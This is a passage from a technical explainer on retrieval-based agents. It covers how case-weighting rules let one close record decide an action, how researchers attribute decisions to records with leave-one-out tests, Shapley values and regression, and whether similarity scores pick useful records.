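Some agents combine their retrieved cases with a formula, and for these one can calculate exactly how much the refund case counts against the other four. Each case i gets a weight wᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and an action's score is the total weight of the cases that ended in it:

score(a) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the cases i that ended in action a

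The agent takes the action with the highest score. The common rules differ only in how they set the weights.

### From one case to an equal vote

The single-nearest-neighbour rule gives the closest case a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, so the customer gets a refund. A majority vote gives each of the k cases a weight of 1/k. With five cases, the vote is 4 to 1 against a refund, and the customer is referred to a human. The refund case is retrieved because its similarity is 0.97, but that score doesn't affect its weight in the vote.

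A designer who wants closer cases to count for more could weight each one by its similarity score s:

wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + s_k)

Weighting the cases by score changes the result very little. The five scores add up to 4.26, so the refund case gets 0.97/4.26, or 23%, instead of 20%. The change is small because top-k retrieval has already dropped the low-scoring records, and the ratios between the remaining scores are close to 1.

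Softmax weighting exaggerates the differences:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s_k/T)]

T is the *temperature*, a positive number that the designer chooses. A very high temperature gives all the cases nearly equal weight, and a temperature near 0 gives nearly all the weight to the closest case. The refund case gets about 22% of the weight at a temperature of 1, 52% at 0.1 and 82% at 0.05. Its weight passes one half between 0.11 and 0.10, and the agent switches to a refund even though the cases and the complaint are the same.

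A simple approximation shows why the temperature matters so much. Suppose m cases all favour the other action and all score g below the closest case. The closest case outweighs them when

exp(g/T) > m

In the parcel example, the other four cases score 0.1475 lower than the refund case on average. At a temperature of 1, the refund case gets exp(0.1475), or about 1.2, times the weight of a case with that average score, so it can outweigh one such case but not two. It can outweigh four at a temperature of 0.1 and 19 at 0.05.

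### When every match is poor

Softmax weights depend only on the gaps between scores. If all five similarities fell by 0.5, the refund case would be a mediocre match at 0.47 but would get the same share of the weight.

Pritzel and colleagues chose the weights for Neural Episodic Control, their game-playing agent, with this kind of problem in mind. They use an inverse-distance kernel, a function that turns the distance between the query embedding h and a stored embedding hᵢ into a raw weight:

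K(h, hᵢ) = 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + δ), with δ = 0.001

Each weight wᵢ is the raw weight divided by the total. The inverse-distance kernel was chosen to avoid putting all the weight on one record when every neighbour is far away, which a Gaussian kernel tends to do because it shrinks exponentially. For two neighbours at squared distances of 20 and 24, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²) gives the closer one about 55 times the weight of the other, while the inverse-distance kernel gives it 1.2 times. At very short distances, the inverse-distance kernel's constant δ is larger than the squared distance, so neighbours count almost equally.

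When all embeddings have length 1, softmax over cosine similarities is equivalent to a Gaussian kernel, because the squared distance between two embeddings with cosine similarity s is 2(1 − s). On the parcel cases, the inverse-distance kernel gives the refund case 59% of the weight, which is enough for a refund. If all five similarities fell by 0.5, its share would drop to 24%. So the inverse-distance kernel limits the influence of the best match when all the matches are poor, but a very close match can still decide the outcome.

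| Rule | Weight of the refund case | Effective number of cases | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single nearest neighbour | 100% | 1.0 | Refund |
| Majority vote | 20% | 5.0 | Human |
| Similarity weighting | 23% | 5.0 | Human |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 22% | 5.0 | Human |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 52% | 3.0 | Refund |
| Softmax, T = 0.05 | 82% | 1.5 | Refund |
| Inverse-distance kernel | 59% | 2.6 | Refund |

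The table applies Pritzel and colleagues' kernel to a vote, whereas their agent keeps a separate memory for each action, averages the reward estimates stored in each memory, and takes the action with the highest average. Blundell and colleagues' earlier agent also searches a separate memory for each action. With separate memories, the refund case wouldn't share weight with the four handovers. If it were the only stored refund, it alone would determine the estimate for refunds, however many handovers the agent had stored. A single record therefore has the most influence over actions the agent has rarely tried.

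Blundell and colleagues' agent also favours exceptional results, because when it repeats an action in exactly the same situation, it keeps the highest total reward it has ever received. They acknowledge that this encourages risky choices where outcomes depend on chance, since one lucky episode can hide many failures. They kept the rule because storing the actual reward did worse in early tests. Pritzel and colleagues' agent instead moves the stored value part of the way towards each new result.

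*Agentic Episodic Control* (2025), which adds a language model to this type of agent, notes that recent work has focused on how agents represent situations. Changing the embedding also affects the weights, because it changes every distance that goes into the kernel.

### The effective number of cases

The *effective number of cases* in the table is one over the sum of the squared weights:

n_eff = 1 / (w₁² + … + w_k²)

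The effective number of cases is n_eff = 1/(w₁² + … + w_k²), where w₁ to w_k are the cases' weights. Five equal weights give 1/(5 × 0.04) = 5, and a single weight of 1 gives 1. If each case's value contains an independent random error with variance σ², the weighted average has an error variance of σ² × (w₁² + … + w_k²), or σ²/n_eff. At a temperature of 0.05, the agent retrieves five cases, but n_eff is only about 1.5, so the error variance is about σ²/1.5 instead of the σ²/5 that equal weights would give.

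One case can still decide the outcome when the effective number is high. At a temperature of 0.1, the effective number is 3.0, yet the refund case has more than half the weight. An effective number of 4 or more rules out such a majority, because the square of a weight over half exceeds 0.25, which alone would bring the effective number below 4. The measure also treats all cases as independent, so four copies of one conversation would count as four cases, though they contain only one decision.

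Translation offers some evidence on how concentrated the weights should be. Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, built a system that retrieves 64 stored translation contexts for each new word and weights them by softmax over negative squared distances. It then mixes the result with the translation model's own prediction:

p(word) = λ p_cases(word) + (1 − λ) p_model(word)

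Khandelwal and colleagues got noticeably worse translations at a temperature of 1 than at 10 or 100, and they describe the low setting as overfitting to the most similar cases. Their temperatures aren't comparable with the 0.1 in the parcel example, because they divide squared distances between lists of 1,024 numbers, which can be far larger than differences between cosines. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) also found that the default temperature wasn't always best. One important reason its system worked well was an approximate search, which can miss the true nearest neighbour, perhaps because this kept the system from relying too heavily on text the model had already seen in training.

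The mixing weight λ limits the combined influence of all the stored cases. If the refund case had 82% of the weight among the cases and λ were 0.5, it would have 41% of the weight in the final prediction, and the model's own prediction could outweigh it. Khandelwal and colleagues use a single tuned value of λ, so the stored cases have the same total weight whether the matches are close or distant.

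### When is one case enough?

If one close case is reliable, adding more distant ones can only dilute it. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, stated their limit on the nearest-neighbour rule's error for M possible labels:

R* ≤ R ≤ R* × (2 − M R* / (M − 1))

where R is the rule's error rate and R* is the Bayes minimum. With two labels, the upper limit becomes 2R*(1 − R*), which gives the 18% in the earlier example where 90% of similar items had label A. If R* is 0, then R is 0 as well. In other words, when a given situation always calls for the same action, one sufficiently close case is all the agent needs.

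Extra cases help when similar situations can turn out differently. In the same 90/10 example, a vote among the three nearest neighbours is wrong 12.2% of the time and a vote among five is wrong 10.7% of the time. The lowest possible error rate is 10%, so most of the possible improvement comes from the first few cases.

These figures assume an unlimited supply of records, drawn independently from the same source as the new task. Cover and Hart also assumed that the odds of each label change smoothly from one situation to the next, apart from some special cases. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, showed that the inequality holds without that condition. The independence assumption is a bigger problem for an agent that stores its own work, because its earlier records influence the later ones.

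A finite bank can also raise the error rate. Suppose the new task has a 90% chance of label A, but the closest record comes from a situation where the chance is only 60%. The two labels then differ with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%, instead of the 18% that would apply if both chances were 90%. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* derives a limit for one particular finite set of records by adding an extra term to the infinite-sample limit. This is closer to an agent's situation, because the agent has only one bank to work with.

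Using more cases reduces random error but brings in less similar situations, which causes bias. Samworth, in *Optimal weighted nearest neighbour classifiers* (2011), worked out this trade-off for large samples. *Stabilized Nearest Neighbor Classifier and Its Statistical Properties* (2014) gives his formula for the error above the Bayes minimum, which is approximately

B₁ Σ wᵢ² + B₂ (Σ αᵢwᵢ / n^(2/d))², with αᵢ = i^(1+2/d) − (i − 1)^(1+2/d)

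Here n is the number of records, d is the number of dimensions, and B₁ and B₂ depend on the problem. The first term, B₁/n_eff, is the random part of the error, and it shrinks as the effective number of cases grows. The second term measures bias and grows as weight moves to more distant neighbours.

For a majority vote among k cases, the α terms add up to k^(1+2/d) and the formula simplifies to

B₁/k + B₂ (k/n)^(4/d)

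With four dimensions, 100 records and both constants set to 1, the sum is 1/k + k/100, in arbitrary units. The best choice is k = 10, where the sum is 0.20, compared with 1.01 at k = 1 and 0.52 at k = 50. With 10,000 records, the best choice is k = 100, because a fuller bank has more cases close to the query. The formula is an approximation for large samples and holds under certain conditions on the weights, so it can't be used to set k for a bank of 100 conversations. It does explain why a small bank favours a small k, even though each choice then rests on fewer cases.

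The refund case's score of 0.97 therefore isn't enough reason to base the decision on that case alone. If refunds depended on each manager's mood, the agent would do better to average over more conversations, even slightly less similar ones.

### Copying the closest case in games and robot tasks

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, tested how well an agent can perform by copying one case. Their baseline, "Retrieve and Play", has no trained policy and instead finds the recorded situation closest to the current one and repeats the action taken there. They gave it expert demonstrations of five robot-arm tasks and three Atari games, and scored the results so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches the expert.

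Retrieve and Play averaged 0.473. JAT/Gato, an agent trained on many other games and tasks, averaged 0.019 on these new ones, or 0.165 when it also received retrieved cases. REGENT, which combines the closest case with a trained network, averaged 0.602. These averages leave out two long Atari games that were difficult for all the methods. Results also varied widely between games. With the most demonstrations, Retrieve and Play scored 0.82 on Ms. Pac-Man and 0.05 on Alien.

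REGENT sets the closest case's weight by its distance d from the current situation:

action = e^(−10d) × (action from the closest case) + (1 − e^(−10d)) × (action from the network)

For games with a fixed list of actions, the formula mixes probabilities. Sridhar and colleagues scale distances so that the 95th percentile of distances to the closest case in that environment equals 1, and they cap larger distances at 1. The closest case has a weight of 0.90 at a distance of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1 and 0.05 at 0.3. Unlike softmax, this rule can give the closest case almost no weight when it is a poor match.

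As the distance to the closest case grows, REGENT also spreads some of that case's probability over the other actions. In an Atari game with 18 actions, the copied action still gets more than half the total probability at distances up to about 0.06, whatever the network predicts. Within that range, an agent that takes the most probable action will always take the copied one.

REGENT depended heavily on the copied action. Without the mixing step, it did no better than random play in new environments. Using other cases also helped. On a robot task of picking an object out of a bin, increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 left Retrieve and Play's score at 0.33 but raised REGENT's from 0.31 to 0.67.

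The network lowered scores on two simulated bodies it hadn't trained on, a running "half-cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. Retrieve and Play averaged 0.164 there and REGENT 0.008, although REGENT reached 0.171 after further training on the new demonstrations. Giving a distant case less weight helps only if the agent has something better to use instead. A customer-service agent that ignored its weak matches would likewise need a model that could apply the shop's refund rules.

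Sridhar and colleagues also give a mathematical bound on how much reward REGENT loses compared with the expert:

loss ≤ min{H, H²(1 − e^(−10D))}

H is the number of steps in the task, and D is the distance from the most isolated situation to its nearest record. For a task of 100 steps, the second expression falls below the trivial limit of 100 only when D is less than about 0.001. The bound therefore supports copying near-exact matches but gives little support for copying looser ones. The bound and the robot and Atari results all concern expert records, so they don't show how well the rule would work when the closest case is wrong.

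### Cases inside a language model's context

REGENT's closest case also affects the action through the network, which reads the 19 closest cases, nearest first, before predicting its own action. The weight e^(−10d) covers only the direct copy, not the case's effect on the network's prediction. Sridhar and colleagues found that reversing or shuffling the order of the cases lowered scores considerably in new Atari games, though each case's distance stayed the same.

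A language-model agent normally has only this second route. The model usually sees only the text of its records, without numerical weights such as the refund conversation's 52% of the vote.

Attention itself uses a softmax, but its scores measure how well pieces of text match rather than how similar whole tasks are. Adding up the attention on a record does not give a clear measure of its weight. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads calculates 1,024 sets of attention weights at each step, and there is no rule for combining them into one share per record. A later record's text may also have absorbed information from an earlier one, so attention to the fourth conversation can carry something from the refund case.

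Even a correct total wouldn't measure the record's effect on the action. In a weighted vote, removing a case with weight w without replacing it multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − w), but a language model has no such rule. For example, two conversations might each have no effect alone but together suggest a policy that the model then follows. The model's training also contributes to the answer, like the second term in the translation formula, but without a known λ.

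Adding records to the prompt gives mixed results for the same reason. *MemMachine* (2026) tested a memory system on 500 questions about long chat histories. With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 87.0% with 20 retrieved episodes to 91.2% with 30, then fell to 89.0% with 50. With GPT-5-mini, it rose slightly, from 92.2% with 20 to 93.0% with 100. The paper suggests that the smaller model is less affected by distracting records, but GPT-5's drop was 11 questions and could partly be chance.

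Other studies found that different numbers of records worked best. *QUMem* (2026) got its highest accuracy with five memories per search and slightly less with ten. *From Experience to Strategy* (2025), which stores general lessons as strategies, got its best results with three. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a memory system called LightMem improved as its list grew from two records to ten but got worse at 20. Another system, A-Mem, gained a lot from longer lists. These tests measure accuracy, which an extra record can raise by supplying a missing fact, even if the model follows the best match just as closely as before.

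If the customer-service agent used a majority vote, raising k from five to ten would cut the refund case's weight from 20% to 10%. If it used a language model, the five extra conversations could make a refund less likely, or more likely if they included another refund, and the similarity scores alone wouldn't be enough to predict the size of the change.

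## How can one tell that a decision depended on a single record?

To find out whether a decision depended on a record, one has to change something and run the agent again. If the customer-service agent gives a refund, its log will show that it retrieved the refund case, but the log would look the same if the agent had ignored that case. A citation from the agent isn't much better evidence. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested six open language models on questions with retrieved passages. The four largest attached citations to 89% to 100% of the facts they supplied from their own training, about as often as to facts they took from the passages.

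### Remove the record and rerun

The easiest test is to run the agent with and without the refund case and compare how often it gives a refund. A researcher can delete the case from the memory bank, in which case a sixth conversation takes its place in the prompt, or delete it from the prompt alone, which leaves four conversations. Deleting it from the bank shows what would happen if the shop lost the record, but the replacement conversation may cause part of the change. Deleting it from the prompt alone avoids that problem.

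Comparing one run with the record and one without it isn't enough, because an agent can change its answer even when its input stays the same. In *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on 3% of one set of questions when given identical input again. The comparison therefore needs a baseline of repeated, unchanged runs. In the earlier example, where an agent took an action in 90 of 100 runs with a record and 60 of 100 without it, the 30-point difference has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With 10 runs of each version and the same rates, the standard error would be about 18 points.

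In longer tasks, a record can affect an early step whose consequences appear much later. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) changes one step of an agent's run, reruns everything after it and compares the range of outcomes. Shah points out that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at a different step from the one where it carries the action out. A test that covers only the agent's next action could therefore miss the record's effect.

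If the model reveals its probabilities, a researcher can score each record without sampling new answers. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the effect of record i on a response R as

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

where Q is the query and C is the full set of records. If removing the refund case lowers the probability of the response from 0.8 to 0.2, the effect is log 4, or about 1.39. Scoring five records takes six passes through the model, one with everything and one without each record.

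Long contexts need many more passes through the model, so Liu and colleagues reuse earlier calculations, score whole paragraphs before sentences, and use a smaller model in place of the large one. Scores from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.88 to 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Combining these shortcuts could make the calculation more than 300 times faster. However, the formula scores the original wording, so the probability can fall just because the agent would word the same refund decision differently.

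### Why averages mislead

Averaging the leave-one-out effect over a whole memory bank can make a sensitive agent look stable. If the bank holds n records and the agent retrieves k, deleting a random record changes the retrieved set with probability k/n. With 1,000 conversations and k = 5, the probability is 0.5%. If only the refund case can change the action, the average effect over all 1,000 deletions is at most 0.1%, even if deleting that case changes the action every time.

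The average also shrinks as the bank grows. With 10,000 conversations it would be at most 0.01%, even though the decision about the parcel would depend on the refund case as much as before. An agent that retrieves only one record, as AgentDriver does, is the extreme case, because deleting that record always changes what it retrieves. A more useful test is to delete only retrieved records, one at a time, and report how often the action changes.

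### When two records are interchangeable

Suppose the agent retrieves two identical refund conversations, and either is enough to make it give a refund. Removing one leaves the other, so the agent still gives the refund. Each conversation has a leave-one-out effect of 0, although removing both would change the decision.

Yuan and colleagues measured this problem in long documents, where a sentence may repeat a figure from a chart. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and whose input contained the necessary fact more than once. When they hid only the location marked as the source, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they hid every known copy, 20% to 53% stayed correct. Between 41% and 56% of the answers were correct in the first test but wrong in the second. These results come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because the fact was repeated.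 In a broader sample from the same benchmark, about one question in five had an exact copy of a required fact outside the marked source.

The researchers' remedy is to remove all the copies together. A model searched for copies and checked each candidate. Hiding the copies it found lowered the survival rate of answers to between 32% and 38% in three models, which closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding every copy the researchers had marked. Hiding every block of text with a matching number or phrase removed at least as many answers but covered three times the area. Removing a group of copies shows that the agent needed their shared content, but not which copy it used.

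### Change the stored action

A researcher can instead keep the refund case and rewrite its outcome, as in the store-credit test described earlier. This takes about as many runs as removal, plus the work of writing a believable alternative, but it can reveal an influence that removal misses. If the model would often give refunds even without any records, deleting the refund case may change nothing, while changing its outcome to store credit may lead the agent to offer that instead.

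Abbas and colleagues tested whether the facts in a model's answers came from the retrieved passages or from training. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value and had relied on its training if it repeated the original. By this test, 1.2% to 15.7% of the facts came from training, depending on the model. The researchers edited every passage containing the value, so these figures don't measure the influence of a single passage.

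The first version of the test mistakenly left the original dates in the passages' titles, where the model could still read them. Editing the titles and leaving out questions that contained the date roughly halved the measured rates. A stored refund record could contain similar traces in the subject line or the customer's thanks.

The size of the edit matters too. Qwen2.5-7B took 4.6% of facts from training when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when the shift was 120 to 200 years. Models can also notice the change. Qwen2.5-14B gave both dates and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases. An implausible edit may therefore make an agent reject a record that it would normally follow.

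*DriftGuard* (2026) applies a similar test to agents' memories. A language model rewrites the suspect part of a memory and keeps the rest. The agent then runs with each version from the same saved state and random seed. The test repeats this comparison three times and counts the memory as having an effect if the action changes in at least two. Three pairs are enough to catch a large effect but not a small one. A memory that changes the action in one pair out of five would meet this threshold only about 10% of the time.

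Duplicates can hide the effect here as well. If the researcher rewrites one of two identical refund conversations, the agent can still follow the other.

### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides a joint result among the things that produced it. Imagine adding the records to the prompt one at a time, in every possible order. A record's Shapley value is the average change it makes when it enters:

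φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

Here v is the chance of a refund with a given set of records, and P is the set already present when record i enters. With two identical refund conversations, the first to enter raises the chance from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. *MeClear* (2026) derives the same pattern for two redundant memories that each cause the same harm.

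The two values add up to the full effect of 1, whereas the two leave-one-out effects add up to 0. But a value of 1/2 can also arise when the agent needs both records:

| Situation | Effect of removing one record | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either record is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The agent needs both | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only record A matters | 1 for A, 0 for B | 1 | 1 for A, 0 for B |

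A researcher who reported only Shapley values would therefore miss whether deleting one record could prevent the refund.

An exact Shapley calculation requires running the agent with every subset of the records. Five records have 32 subsets, which takes 640 runs if each subset is run 20 times, and 20 records have more than a million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, notes that exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents.

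Sampling some of the orders takes less computation than trying them all. Shah tested a sampled version for agent steps on artificial examples with a known cause. It assigned values of 0.44 and 0.45 to two interacting steps and about 0 to an irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, close to the correct 0.91. A real agent's behaviour is harder to model than these examples.

*MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that manage investments, reduces the number of runs by testing a chosen half of the 16 combinations of four factors. If three-way interactions are negligible, the result equals the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a record's effect over all subsets of the others with equal weight. The Banzhaf value is less sensitive to noisy results than the Shapley value. Both methods assign 1/2 to each of two identical records. With three identical records, the Shapley value of each is 1/3 but the Banzhaf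 value is 1/4, so the Banzhaf values no longer add up to the full effect.

### Regression on which records were present

A researcher with many records can give the agent random groups of them and use regression to estimate how each record's presence relates to success. *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (2022) used this approach for demonstrations in a language model's prompt. Li, Zhao and colleagues applied it to a simulated robot arm in *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026). At each step, the model retrieved the four recorded frames most similar to the robot's current camera image and used them to choose a movement.

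Each task had 20 demonstrations. The researchers drew 60 random pools of five, ran the robot ten times with each pool from the same set of ten starting states, and recorded how often it succeeded. They then calculated a score for every demonstration:

φ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy, with λ = 1

X has a row for each pool and a column for each demonstration. An entry is 1 if the pool contained the demonstration and 0 if not. The list y holds the pools' success rates. The researchers subtracted the average from each column of X and from y before fitting. The λ term makes this a *ridge regression*, which pulls the scores towards zero so that a few lucky runs don't produce extreme values. On average, a demonstration appears in 15 of the 60 pools, so the regression compares about 150 runs that had it to about 450 that didn't.

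The scores are only relative, because every pool has five places and a demonstration can enter only by replacing another. Adding 0.1 to all 20 scores would raise every pool's predicted success by 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 from the model's constant term would cancel the change. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that when an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, the outcomes can't determine how much credit any one of them deserves. It also shows that no method can separate the effects of two memories from a log in which the agent always retrieved them together. Random pools avoid this second problem by splitting up such pairs.

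The individual scores were very noisy. With a true success rate of 50%, ten runs give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and Li and colleagues found that chance could account for 73% to 100% of the variation between pools. They recalculated the scores separately from two halves of the starting states. Across 20 tasks, the rank correlation between the halves averaged only 0.14 (1 means the same order and 0 no relationship) and ranged from −0.47 to 0.66. The overlap between the two top-five lists, measured as the number of shared demonstrations divided by the number on at least one list, averaged 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for two random lists.

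The ranking was still informative in aggregate. For each task, the researchers tested the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring demonstrations, starting from 40 new states. Over 19 tasks, the high-scoring pools succeeded 22.6 percentage points more often. Because the noise in the scores came from other runs, an uninformative ranking would have given both groups the same expected success.

Part of the explanation is that each half used only half the data. If the errors in the two halves were independent, a standard correction gives a correlation of about 0.5 between the full scores and the demonstrations' true effects. Choosing five demonstrations at a time and averaging over 19 tasks then cancels many of the remaining errors. The scores are good enough for choosing a group, but they can't reliably show that the third-ranked demonstration is better than the eighth.

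Li and colleagues also withdrew six conclusions that had looked convincing partway through the study. One, based on a single random draw, was that 15 pools gave scores as good as 60 did. The full procedure took 600 runs and about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor for each task. It estimates a demonstration's average effect on success, so it can miss a record that decided a single action.

### Attribution for a single response

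*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar regression to trace one response to the text in its context. It keeps or drops each sentence at random and measures the probability p of the original response, usually repeating this between 32 and 256 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts log(p/(1 − p)) from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, gives many sentences a weight of exactly zero, which suits responses that depend on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, ContextCite used 32 random versions of the context, while a leave-one-out test would need 99 passes.

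The researchers tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. They measured how far the response's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random groups of sentences. Using 32 altered versions of the context, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights and text similarity. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction first in more than 95% of tests. Liu and colleagues later approximated leave-one-out scores as closely as ContextCite did, with much less computation, but leave-one-out scores can miss a record's influence when the context contains a duplicate of it.

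ContextCite divides the credit among duplicates instead. Suppose the response is certain when either of two identical sentences is present and impossible when both are absent. The probability of the response is 1 when the first sentence is present and averages 1/2 when it is absent, because the second is still there half the time. The difference is therefore 1/2 for each sentence, setting aside the logarithm and LASSO. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in documents. When the input contained a copy, the block with the marked fact ranked 13th on average instead of about third, and its score was about a third as large.

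*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that repetition can also inflate the total credit, because each copy gives the method another chance to detect an effect. Its alternative, RISE, credits text only for information that the model couldn't recover from the rest of the context. Two identical records would therefore each get little credit, so RISE could also miss that the agent needed one of them.

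Abbas and colleagues used their edited passages to test whether attribution scores can show if a fact came from the passages or from training. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random fact of one kind above a random fact of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested. They argue that removing a passage measures how much it contributes to a response's probability, which doesn't always show where the fact came from.

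The study's best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages, and their scores averaged 0.79. But these methods mainly detected which facts the model could supply without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could supply 220 of the facts this way, yet it followed the edited passages on 191 of them. Likewise, a customer-service agent that would often give refunds anyway may still be following the refund case. Rewriting the case's outcome would test this more directly than removing the case.

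## Does the similarity score pick the record that helps?

Removing or rewriting a record shows how much it mattered once the agent had retrieved it, but not whether the agent retrieved the right one. The *utility* of a record is how much having it in context raises the agent's chance of success, which researchers estimate by running the agent many times with different records. Agents use a similarity score instead because it takes very little compute and is available before they act. This works well only if the records most similar to the task are also the ones that help.

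### What the scores compare

A customer writes "My parcel arrived damaged", and the memory bank holds two old complaints, "My parcel arrived late" and "The box was crushed". A score that counts shared words ranks the late-parcel complaint first, because it shares three of the query's four words and the crushed-box complaint shares none. BM25, the standard score of this kind, gives rare words more weight than common ones, but the crushed-box complaint would still score zero. Cosine similarity between text embeddings should favour the crushed-box complaint, which is closer in meaning. If the customers had attached photographs, the agent could compare image embeddings instead, but the best match might be a complaint with the same brown box on the same kind of doormat, regardless of what was wrong with the contents.

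Two other kinds of score depend more on the designer. One compares hand-chosen features, such as the traffic measurements used by the network agent described earlier. The other comes from a learned retriever, a model trained to rank records. It can be trained, for instance, to give higher scores to examples that made a language model's correct answer more probable. This trains the retriever directly for utility, but it requires data on how the language model performed with different examples.

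The choice of score can matter a lot. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten long conversations and let it read five retrieved records for each question. They stored the conversations as raw text, as extracted facts and as summaries. Averaged over the three formats, accuracy was 57.1% with BM25, 73.4% with cosine similarity and 77.2% with a hybrid, in which GPT-5.2 chose the best five records from a longer list of BM25 and cosine results. Accuracy varied by 11 to 28 points across search methods when the storage format was fixed, and by 8 to 13 points across formats when the search method was fixed.

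With raw text and cosine similarity, a language model that could see the correct answer judged only 25.5% of the retrieved records relevant, or about 1.3 out of every five. The agent lacked the information it needed on 15.8% of questions. On another 5.4%, it had at least one relevant record and still answered wrongly. The hybrid search lowered the share of questions with missing information to 11.4%, while the share answered wrongly despite a relevant record rose slightly to 6.2%. Retrieval was therefore the bigger problem, although the missing-information figure also includes questions whose answers the memory bank didn't contain in enough detail.

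These results come from one model and one set of factual questions. A record helps with such a question if it contains the answer. Choosing an action is harder, because a record can describe a very similar situation and still contain the wrong action.

For example, suppose the shop refunds damaged goods for 30 days after delivery. Two customers send the same message, one three days after delivery and the other after 45 days. The agent should give the first a refund and refuse the second, but any score that compares only their messages treats the two cases as identical. The designer could add the number of days as a feature. Under the network agent's rule, 3 and 45 days differ by 42/45, or 0.93. If the score averages this with nine features on which the cases agree, the average difference is only 0.09, so the two cases still look very similar. The designer would have to know in advance that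 the number of days deserved extra weight.

Robots face the same problem with images. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, give the example of a packing robot that can already grasp every part but needs a demonstration to learn the order in which to pack them. The same visible scene can then require different actions, and the robot can't determine which one is right by comparing camera images.

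### Cosine scores depend on how the embedding was trained

Even when the text contains the right information, cosine similarity may not reflect it. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus studied simple recommendation models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). These models learn a list of numbers for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their two lists.

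Suppose a user has the list (2, 3) and two films have the lists (1, 1) and (1, −1). The user's dot products with the films are 5 and −1, so the model recommends the first film. The cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the user's second number by 10 and dividing each film's second number by 10 gives (2, 30) for the user and (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) for the films. The dot products don't change, so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine between the films is now 0.98.

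*Regularization*, a penalty that discourages large numbers, determines whether training leads to a single one of these versions. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item lists, rescaling doesn't change the penalty, so the cosines are arbitrary. In one extreme case, a permitted rescaling gives every item a cosine of 0 with every other item. If the penalty applies to the two sets of lists separately, the cosines are unique, but whether they are the best measure of similarity is still an open question. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups. Different reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different results for which items were alike.

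One remedy is to train the embedding with cosine similarity from the start. Most current text-search models do something close to this by giving every embedding the same length, which prevents the rescaling in this example. The problem is more likely to affect an agent that uses embeddings trained for another purpose. Steck and colleagues proved their result only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems because training them combines several kinds of regularization.

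Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between embeddings from BERT, an early language model built on a deep network, understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements. The size of the problem varies between encoders, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check for whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder.

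So a score of 0.97 has no fixed meaning. Suppose another embedding ranked the five parcel cases in the same order but scored the refund case 0.90, with the other four scores unchanged. Under softmax weighting at a temperature of 0.1, the refund case would count for only about 2.2 times as much as the average of the other four. It would no longer outweigh them combined, so the agent would pass the customer to a human.

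### Records that match almost everything

Some records rank highly for many queries that have little in common. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call such points *hubs*. For each point x in a set of data, they count

N_k(x) = the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours

The average count is always k, because each point contributes k neighbours, but the counts can be very unequal. The researchers generated 10,000 random points and counted neighbours with k = 5. In three dimensions, no count was much above a dozen. In 100 dimensions, with normally distributed coordinates, the highest counts were in the hundreds.

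Hubs form because some points are closer than others to the centre of the data. For independent random points, the expected squared distance from a point x to another point y is

‖x‖² + E‖y‖²

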